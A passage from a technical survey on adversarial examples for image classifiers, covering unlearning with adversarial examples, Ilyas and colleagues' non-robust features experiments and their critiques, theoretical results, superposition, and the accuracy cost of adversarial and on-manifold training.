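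The way the researchers tuned the methods probably explains this. For each method, they searched learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 and judged the result by its average gap from a retrained model. The gap averages the absolute differences in four measures: accuracy on the forget set, on the remaining data and on the test set, and the membership attack's AUC. For random wrong labels, the gap was about 4.3 points, nearly all from the forget set and the membership attack. An unaltered model would score about the same. If every learning rate large enough to change the predictions badly damages clean accuracy, the lowest gap comes from a rate too small to change them.

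Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the correct labels, failed in the opposite way. Its clean accuracy was 5.09%, lower than random guessing. With a forget set of 50%, it kept 92.65% clean accuracy and still classified every forget image correctly. The researchers tuned each method on a separate random subset, so a learning rate that seemed safe there may have been too high for the images in the final test.

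Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report two very different results for fine-tuning on clean images with adversarial labels. With a forget set of 50% and full access to the remaining data, clean accuracy was 50.16% in one table and 94.62% in another. The tables use different membership attacks to score unlearning, but the choice of attack cannot affect a given model's clean accuracy. The fine-tuning settings presumably differed, so a reader who saw only one table would draw the wrong conclusion about how harmful this kind of data is.

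The control experiment avoids this problem by using the same schedule for every set. Its result therefore holds for a learning rate that starts at 0.01, but not for every rate. The unlearning tables show that fine-tuning on mislabelled clean images need not cause forgetting if the updates are small enough.

The same learning rate moves the model by different amounts on each set, because the size of an update also depends on the loss. In the ten-number example, one step on the adversarial input with the wrong label, at a learning rate of 0.01, moved the clean input's score from −3 to −2.92. A step on the clean input with the same wrong label would move it to about −2.34, a change roughly eight times as large. To have the same effect as the adversarial step, the clean step would need a learning rate of about 0.0012.

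A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on each set at many learning rates and plot clean accuracy against how well the model has learned the set's labels. If the model kept higher clean accuracy with the adversarial set at every level of learning, the choice of learning rate could not explain the result. However, the model already predicts every label in the adversarial set before fine-tuning, so the share of predictions that match the labels cannot measure progress on that set. The drop in the model's confidence on the original images would be a more useful measure, and lowering that confidence is also the purpose of the method.

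### Models that resist attack

AMUN's examples should be harder to find near the training images of a robust model, one built or trained to resist small perturbations. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested two kinds of robust model. In the first, they limited how much each layer could stretch the differences between its inputs, which bounds how quickly the model's scores can change as an image changes. They trained the second with TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

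| Clean accuracy | Retrained | AMUN with remaining data | AMUN without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited layers, forget 10% | 89.01% | 86.94% | 87.55% |
| Limited layers, forget 50% | 85.76% | 87.38% | 87.39% |
| TRADES, forget 10% | 81.72% | 84.99% | 79.74% |

For more than 97% of images, the adversarial example was further from the original image on models with limited layers than on ordinary models. Clean accuracy after AMUN was still at most about two points below the retrained model's. This suggests that fine-tuning on a model's own mistakes can be fairly harmless even when the mistakes are not very close to the training images.

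The remaining data made little difference for the models with limited layers but added about five points for the TRADES model. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and further training on many clean images may have restored some of it while reducing robustness. This is only a possible explanation, because there are no figures for robustness after fine-tuning. There is also no direct evidence of how much mislabelled clean images would harm a robust model, because the experiment with control sets used an ordinary ResNet-18.

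### Adversarial examples as substitutes for missing data

The idea that wrongly labelled adversarial examples can preserve accuracy is slightly older than AMUN. *Learning to Unlearn* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses them to protect a model during a much harsher form of unlearning, which aims to make the model misclassify every image in the forget set without access to any of the remaining data.

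Their main comparison method was gradient ascent on the forget images. To limit the damage, they added a second loss computed on adversarial examples:

1. For each forget image, choose a wrong class at random.
2. Run a targeted PGD attack towards that class for 100 steps, within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.4.
3. Repeat until there are 20 adversarial examples per image for CIFAR-10, or 200 for ImageNet.
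4. Raise the loss on the forget images while lowering the loss on the adversarial examples, with the target classes as labels.
5. Stop when the model misclassifies the whole forget set.

When a targeted attack succeeds, the model wrongly predicts the target class, so the adversarial example and its target class form the same kind of pair that AMUN uses. The mistakes are less mild than AMUN's because the target class is random rather than the easiest one to reach.

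The table shows clean accuracy after unlearning. It began at 92.59% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 76.01% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Images to forget | CIFAR-10, gradient ascent | CIFAR-10, with adversarial examples | ImageNet, gradient ascent | ImageNet, with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.87% | 65.14% | 56.70% | 70.36% |
| 64 | 9.28% | 62.23% | 31.10% | 65.51% |
| 128 | 7.11% | 49.47% | 17.08% | 57.34% |
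| 256 | 6.47% | 36.69% | 0.46% | 38.25% |

Accuracy fell much less with the adversarial examples in every case, but it still fell a long way. Cha and colleagues argue that these examples mimic the missing data. A perturbation towards a class contains features that the model associates with that class, so training on it helps preserve the model's earlier decision boundaries.

These results support the claim that a model's own mistakes do limited harm, since adding them reduced the harm from other data. They are weaker evidence that the adversarial perturbation matters, because the comparison was with adding no images. A control set of random noise or unrelated photographs, labelled with the model's own predictions, might also have kept the decision boundaries from shifting.

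Cha and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to correct its mistakes on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The photographs are natural and their labels are correct, so these image-label pairs belong to the natural data distribution. The original model predicted none of the labels, so the pairs do not match the model-imposed distribution.

Fine-tuning on 16 of these photographs lowered clean accuracy from 76.15% to 73.21%, and fine-tuning on 128 lowered it to 66.73%, a loss of more than nine points even though the images were natural and correctly labeled. The photographs are unusual, though, and 128 of them can cover at most 128 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so class imbalance may account for part of the loss.

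Adding adversarial examples to the 128 photographs raised clean accuracy to 72.36%, but the model learned to classify only 83.44% of the photographs correctly, down from 100%. The method may therefore have preserved some clean accuracy because the model learned less, as with the rival unlearning methods. With only 16 photographs, both methods corrected every mistake, and adding adversarial examples left clean accuracy lower, at 70.89%.

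### Checklist for repeating the test

The curves for the control sets come from one architecture and one dataset. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Adversarial Machine UNlearning (AMUN)* (2025) mentions further unlearning experiments with other architectures and datasets, and the comparison with control sets would be worth repeating on those.

1. **Train several original models.** Lanyon and colleagues (2025) recommend testing unlearning methods on models from several training seeds, the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating the fine-tuning on a single original model does not show how much the result depends on that model.
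2. **Set aside images for tuning.** Choose learning rates and stopping times on a validation set, and use the test set only for the final measurement. At an accuracy of about 92%, 10,000 test images give a standard error of 0.27 points, so a difference of half a point in one run means little.
3. **Make the adversarial examples on the model that will be fine-tuned.** Examples made on a separately trained network do not always fool this one. For each example, record the distance from the original, the wrong label and the probability the model gives to it.
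4. **Check the labels at the point of use.** Count how many images still receive their stored labels from the original model after any rounding, cropping or flipping.
5. **Build every control set from the same source images.** Include all four mislabelled controls and the clean baseline, with equal numbers of images. Add adversarial inputs with their correct labels, which the original experiment lacked, to separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the labels.
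6. **Record the starting loss of each set.** Report it alongside the accuracy results, because a set with a higher loss will usually produce larger updates at the same learning rate.
7. **Run each set alone and in both mixtures with clean data.** Match the number of updates as well as the number of epochs, and use the clean baseline to measure the effect of restarting training at a higher learning rate.
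8. **Include a run with a learning rate of zero.** ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of their inputs. These averages can change during fine-tuning even if the weights do not, so clean accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the labels.
9. **Try a range of learning rates on every set.** Report all the results, including those where the model barely changed or collapsed, and measure how far the weights moved in each run.
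10. **Measure accuracy and confidence after every epoch.** Do so separately for the source images, the other training images and the test images. If a set leaves clean accuracy intact, the results for the source images will show whether the model learned anything from it.

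## Training from scratch on adversarial examples with wrong labels

A fine-tuned model's clean accuracy may be left over from its original training. Training a network from random weights is a stronger test because the network has no earlier accuracy to retain. If it trains only on adversarial examples with wrong labels and then classifies clean images correctly, it must have learned about the correct classes from those examples.

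In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained new networks from scratch on adversarial examples with wrong labels, and the networks scored far above chance on CIFAR-10. They concluded that adversarial perturbations contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

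### Non-robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over natural data. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

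$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

A faint pattern spread over a whole image can behave this way. Suppose a pattern shifts each of an image's 3,072 pixel values up or down by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reverses for the other class. If each value also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single value reveals almost nothing about the class. But adding the values the pattern raises and subtracting those it lowers gives a total that, measured from its average over both classes, has a mean of 15.4 for one class and −15.4 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The sign of this total identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each value by 0.01, an $\ell_2$ distance of about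 0.55.

A pattern that people do not notice could be as much a part of the natural data distribution as ears or tails. An altered image could therefore lie off the data manifold and still contain a pattern that natural images of another class share.

### The random-target and fixed-target datasets

The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on clean images.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image.
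3. Run 100 steps of PGD towards $t$, within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet.
4. Store the altered image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network on these pairs alone, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

In the random-target dataset, the target class $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so an image's visible content before the attack is unrelated to its label, and about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels are still correct by chance. In the fixed-target dataset, $t$ is always the class after the correct one in a fixed order, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog is labelled "horse".

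The fixed-target dataset is harder because the visible content predicts the assigned label perfectly. A network can fit the data by learning to label images that look like dogs as frogs, for example, but it would then score 0% on clean images. To score well, it has to rely on the perturbations instead of the visible content.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Restricted ImageNet clean accuracy |
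|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target adversarial examples | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target adversarial examples | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. Unless the researchers rebalanced the test set, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

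Ilyas and colleagues could not use held-out adversarial examples to decide when to stop training, because performance on those examples does not predict clean accuracy, so they reported accuracy at the end of training. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, where the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%. The results are therefore unlikely to come from repeated tuning on the standard test set.

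To check whether the fixed-target network had relied more on the perturbations or on the visible content, the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels. The network's predictions matched only 16.2% of the shifted labels, compared with 43.7% of the correct ones, so it had relied more on the perturbations.

They then rebuilt the dataset using an adversarially trained model in place of the standard ResNet-50. A network trained on it matched 5.8% of the correct labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones. Small perturbations rarely change a robust model's prediction, so the network could learn little from these images except their visible content.

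Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures with the highest clean accuracy. This supports their view that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features.

### Leakage from visible features

In August 2019, *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments on the paper, along with its authors' replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations contained traces of robust features.

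Small shifts in a feature can teach a network the correct rule in the random-target dataset. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the attack can shift the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label, half the images labelled "cat" are cats at 1.1 and half are dogs at −0.9, so their average is 0.1. Images labelled "dog" average −0.1. The shift is too small to reverse the feature in any one image, but a network could learn from the averages that positive values mean "cat". In the fixed-target dataset, every image labelled "cat" is a dog at −0.9, so the same feature teaches the wrong rule.

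Goh measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear model. It scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target dataset and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target one. Goh compares 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of it than Goh's comparison suggests. The estimate is a lower bound, since a deep network could use robust features that a linear classifier cannot.

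Goh found no leakage in the fixed-target dataset and accepted that non-robust features probably account for most of the accuracy of models trained on it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the dataset partly to rule out leakage. The fixed-target dataset is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features, even though models trained on it are less accurate.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations contain features of the target class that people can recognise, and that networks trained on the perturbations learn from these features. If so, the perturbations would still match their assigned labels, but their features would be easier for people to understand than Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

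### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network without using features that other networks share. The attack on a network $f$ lowers the sum

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are ten other ResNet-18s trained on the same data. The left-hand term pushes $f$ towards the target class, while the average keeps the other ten networks on the correct class $y$. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples and with ordinary PGD examples.

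| Attack | Fools a new network | Clean accuracy after training | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time, so the labels in both datasets almost always matched its predictions. However, only the new networks trained on PGD examples learned anything useful about clean images. An example can therefore belong to the model-imposed distribution without containing features that generalise.

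Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing flaws in models would therefore not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, because other networks do not learn useful features from examples that do not fool them.

They also rejected the idea that PGD leaks only a small amount of non-robust features, because the network would then have learned mostly the visible clue. Their own fixed-target network supports this argument, since it matched more of the correct labels than the shifted ones. But in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ experiment with ordinary PGD, the network matched more of the shifted labels. Which clue the network mostly learns seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

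Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data seem to contain no non-robust features. The images were black or white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, changes of 0.01 flipped nearly all its predictions. The network was still robust after one epoch, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

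Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target result also implies that imperceptible perturbations to every training image could make a classifier mislabel many clean images, even if all its training labels were correct. Renaming every class as the one before it makes the assigned labels correct without changing any image. By symmetry, a network trained on these correctly labelled images would assign the previous class to 43.7% of clean test images. For example, it would label some cats as birds.

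### Learning from mistakes without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, removed the perturbations altogether:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, which gives 63.1% clean accuracy.
2. Label all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions.
3. Discard every image with a correct prediction, which leaves 18,768 unmodified images with wrong labels.
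4. Train a new ResNet-18 on these images alone.

The new network scored 49.7% on the clean test set. Wallace describes this as a form of distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs. Each mistake contains some information about the network that made it, so training on many of them can transfer much of what the original network had learned.

The inputs can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits, then used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on those labelled pictures scored 91.0% on handwritten digits, and 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the pictures' brightness and contrast to match the digits.

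Wallace correctly concluded that the perturbations in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment were not necessary for learning, but this does not show that they contributed nothing. Without them, the fixed-target labels would have taught only the shifted rule. Wallace's labels were also the network's own predictions for the images they were attached to, unlike the adversarial labels that AMUN's control set gave to clean images.

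Engstrom and colleagues replied that this kind of distillation is consistent with their hypothesis. Their experiment worked even across different architectures, so the new networks must have learned the original network's features rather than simply recovered its weights. For example, a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a green field as a frog. A new network trained on that label can learn the same association, which helps it classify clean images because many real frogs appear against green backgrounds.

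They also argued that matching a network's predictions on many inputs is not enough to reproduce the network, since Nakkiran's examples matched those predictions almost perfectly, yet a network trained on them learned nothing useful. But Nakkiran had used only fixed targets, so the visible clue to the label might have overwhelmed whatever the perturbations contained. Random targets would avoid this problem.

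### Separating features from flaws

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on adversarial examples with wrong labels. Networks trained on random-target examples made with Nakkiran's attack scored 11.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about the same as guessing, while those trained on ordinary PGD examples scored 62.0%. With fixed targets, the scores were 7.8% for Nakkiran's attack and 33.4% for PGD.

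Crawford and colleagues call examples that do not rely on features of the data "adversarial bugs". To identify them, they train four more networks with the same architecture and method as the one under attack, but with different random starting weights. They then measure how much the attack changes the four networks' average label probabilities $\tilde f$:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

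$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between clean images of the original class $y$ and the target class $t$. A value of 1 means that the other networks' predictions for $x$ and $x'$ differ as much as their predictions for real images of the two classes do on average. A value near 0 means that the attack barely changes their predictions, so it probably exploits a flaw in the attacked network.

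The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10 for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The attack was PGD with 100 steps. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little increase in loss.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
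|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

For a standard network, most successful examples were therefore bugs at the smallest limit, but almost none were bugs at a limit of 8. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, but PGD tends to alter features once the limit allows it. An attack that stops soon after the first mistake, as AMUN's search roughly does, may produce more bugs than an attack with a large fixed limit.

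The two kinds of example also respond differently to ordinary image processing. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 16 out of 255. PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original class. A researcher can run this test without training extra networks, provided that the attacked model was trained with the same kinds of image processing.

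Sharpness-aware minimisation reduced the share of bugs but did not make the features harder to change. The average $\ell_2$ distance needed to change them was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

The measure assumes that networks trained in the same way share features of the data but not flaws. If all five networks had the same flaw, for instance because they share an architecture, $JS_\Delta$ would count it as a feature. The evidence that networks learn nothing from examples with low values comes from examples constructed with Nakkiran's attack to have low values. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a spectrum, so the percentages depend on the cut-off.

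### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that learning from perturbations can work in a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1, and its training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost nothing in common. After long training, such a network makes the same decisions as a linear classifier with weights

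$$w = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$$

where each $\lambda_n$ is positive. An attack on this classifier towards the label $t_n$ adds $\epsilon\, t_n w/\|w\|$ to image $x_n$. Every perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the whole training set, with the correct labels built in.

A new network trained on the altered images with the labels $t_n$ ends up with the weights

$$w' = \sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\left(x_n + \epsilon\, t_n \frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) = \sum_n \lambda'_n t_n x_n + \epsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|}\sum_n \lambda'_n$$

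The label $t_n$ enters the perturbation term twice, once through the attack and once through the training. Since $t_n^2 = 1$, the label cancels out, so every perturbation pushes the new network towards the original classifier regardless of the label. The remaining sum is over the original images and contains what the network learns from their visible content.

If the labels are random, the visible content doesn't consistently favor any label, so the perturbations determine the prediction for most new images. The exceptions are images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. Kumano and colleagues also proved that a network can learn to classify natural data by training only on random noise with perturbations added. That result can't be due to content already in the photographs, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture.

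Fixed targets are also harder in the theory. With two classes, every label is reversed, so the visible content and the perturbations push the classifier toward opposite predictions. If all $N$ images have length $\sqrt{d}$, are exactly orthogonal and have equal weight, the perturbations outweigh the visible content only when $\epsilon > \sqrt{d/N}$. But the theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be at most of about that order, so it cannot establish whether they do, and Kumano and colleagues need an extra assumption to treat reversed labels.

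The orthogonality condition is also unrealistic for CIFAR-10, where at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images could be mutually orthogonal. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same researchers dropped this condition and allowed any data distribution, any perturbation size and a standard one-step gradient attack. They proved that the original and new networks classify inputs the same way when those inputs are far enough from certain decision boundaries.

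The proof requires a very wide network, whose width must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that square is about 9.4 million, although a width of about 100 was enough in the paper's experiments on artificial data. The weights of such wide networks barely change during training, so the proof may not describe how a ResNet learns features.

### A Gaussian example that does not carry over

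Simple models can also succeed for reasons that do not apply to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) studied two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\mu$ positive. A linear classifier with all positive weights is as accurate as possible on this data. Hayes trained a linear classifier on adversarial examples that kept their original labels but were perturbed enough to move most inputs to the other class's side, so almost all the data looked mislabelled.

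With a simple linear loss and learning rate $\eta$, each weight changes on average by

$$\eta\,\big(\mu - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\theta)\big)$$

The attack always moves the weight towards zero, while the data always increase it. With $\mu = 1$, $\epsilon = 1.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a positive weight falls by 0.25 per step and a negative one rises by 1.25. A weight that starts just above zero therefore cycles through six values, only one of which is negative, so training will probably stop at a positive weight.

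With 100 inputs and $\epsilon$ up to $4\mu$, the classifier reached perfect clean accuracy. At $10\mu$, accuracy with one loss function swung between 0% and 100% during training. A ResNet-18 trained the same way on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 10% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by about half its range or more.

In the Gaussian setting, the attack adapts to the learner at every step, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' datasets stay fixed during training. The mechanisms therefore differ, and the Gaussian result does not explain their result. It is still a reason to test any theory of learning from perturbations, including the theorems for small networks, on real images.

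### Superposition

Non-robust features explain what a perturbation contains but not why a small one can have a large effect inside a network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The network gives these features overlapping directions, so activating one slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once.

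An attacker can activate many of these features together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the target's activation rises by 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.005. The perturbation looks like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. They found that more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also uses small artificial models to study this link.

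The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate activations into individual features, on ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately, which suggests that these models have less superposition. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, adversarial images made with PGD activated an average of 351 features, compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in these models, so they did not show that it makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples.

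They explain Ilyas and colleagues' result by saying that adversarial attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this by training a network on wrongly labelled attacks. The explanation would also require features to overlap in similar ways across separately trained networks, because the fixed-target dataset worked as training data for architectures other than the one used to produce it. A direct test would be to make versions of the dataset using source networks with different amounts of superposition, then compare the clean accuracy of new networks trained on each version.

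## Training on adversarial examples with the correct labels

Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, usually lowers clean accuracy, even though networks can learn to classify clean images from adversarial examples with wrong labels. With the correct label, the image-label pair is consistent with the natural data, but the label no longer matches the model's prediction.

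### The training objective

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point near each training image, rather than at the image itself:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_n\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x_n + \delta_n, y_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is a training image, $y_n$ its correct label and $\delta_n$ the perturbation. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it:

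1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on the current model to find a perturbation of each image, within the limit, that gives a high loss.
3. Update the model to lower its loss on the altered images.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

The examples change as the model changes, unlike those in AMUN or in Ilyas and colleagues' work. Some versions mix in clean images, and Stutz and colleagues used half clean and half adversarial images.

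The two-dimensional example shows when this training should be harmless. The classifier's score is $x_1 + 20x_2$, and only $x_1$ carries information about the class. If an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.06, the score at (1, 0) can fall by 0.06 × 21 = 1.26, which flips the prediction. Adversarial training would shrink the weight of 20 without hurting clean accuracy, because $x_2$ doesn't help predict the class. But if the attack relies on a faint pattern that identifies the class 99.7% of the time, as in the earlier example of a non-robust feature, a model that learns to ignore the pattern loses useful information about the class.

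### The cost in clean accuracy

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-10. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% accuracy under a PGD attack. Adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under attack. TRADES, which adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack, gave 84.0% clean accuracy and 55.4% under attack.

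Papers on robust models often leave out the ordinary model's accuracy, which makes the loss in clean accuracy hard to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore provides ordinary baselines for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers. The accuracy gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a matched architecture |
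|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The matched comparison is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. It is still approximate, because for about half the models Bunzel had no ordinary result for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average gaps ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The ordinary results also come from other people's training runs, and some robust models had extra training data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy.

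The leaderboard's models date from 2018 to 2024, and the better ones lose less clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under a standard set of four attacks, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Only two robust models beat their matched baselines, by 0.4 points each. Clean accuracy also varies widely with architecture. In the ImageNet results of *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training robust models, it ranged from 49.14% for VGG13, an early design, to 75.05% for Swin-B, a newer one.

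These figures are not directly comparable with AMUN's loss of one to five points, because AMUN's fine-tuning is brief and usually includes clean images, while most of these models were trained against strong attacks throughout.

### Training on the manifold

If adversarial training costs accuracy because its images leave the data manifold, then examples that stay on the manifold should cost less. Stutz and colleagues tested this by attacking each image's latent numbers $z_n$ instead of its pixels:

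$$\min_\theta \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta_n\| \leq \eta} L\big(\theta, \text{dec}(z_n + \zeta_n), y_n\big)$$

Here dec is the decoder. This training clearly lowered test error on FONTS, the letter dataset with a known manifold, especially with few training images. The gain was still substantial on EMNIST's handwritten characters. It largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generative models were less accurate.

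Using changes already known to be natural avoids relying on a poor generator. Stutz and colleagues let the attacker shift, shear, scale and rotate each image, which restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST. Random transformations helped less, so part of the benefit came from searching for difficult images.

Ordinary adversarial training raised the test error on FONTS, but with roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images, a small ResNet trained this way matched the accuracy of training without adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues say the error rises because the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the task itself.

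In another experiment, they replaced the class-specific generators with one generator for all classes. The images came from much the same kind of generator as before, but a small latent change could now turn a letter into a different letter, so the original label was no longer reliable. On-manifold training then gave slightly worse accuracy than ordinary training. An adversarial example on the manifold therefore also needs a correct label to be useful.

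Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tried on-manifold training on more varied images. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest StyleGAN image they could find. These images lie exactly on the generator's manifold, which only approximates the manifold of real photographs.

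They trained ResNet-50s on these images with pixel attacks of up to 4/255, latent attacks, or both. They call the combination dual manifold adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy, generated images | Clean accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 67.21% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attack | 73.31% | 71.08% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
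| Latent attack, one step | 80.77% | 79.15% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent attack, five steps | 78.10% | 73.88% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both attacks | 77.96% | 74.72% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

The two attack columns are for generated images. On those images, training with latent attacks raised clean accuracy by three to six points, while training with pixel attacks lowered it by 1.4 points. Training with both attacks kept most of the gain in clean accuracy and nearly all the resistance to pixel attacks.

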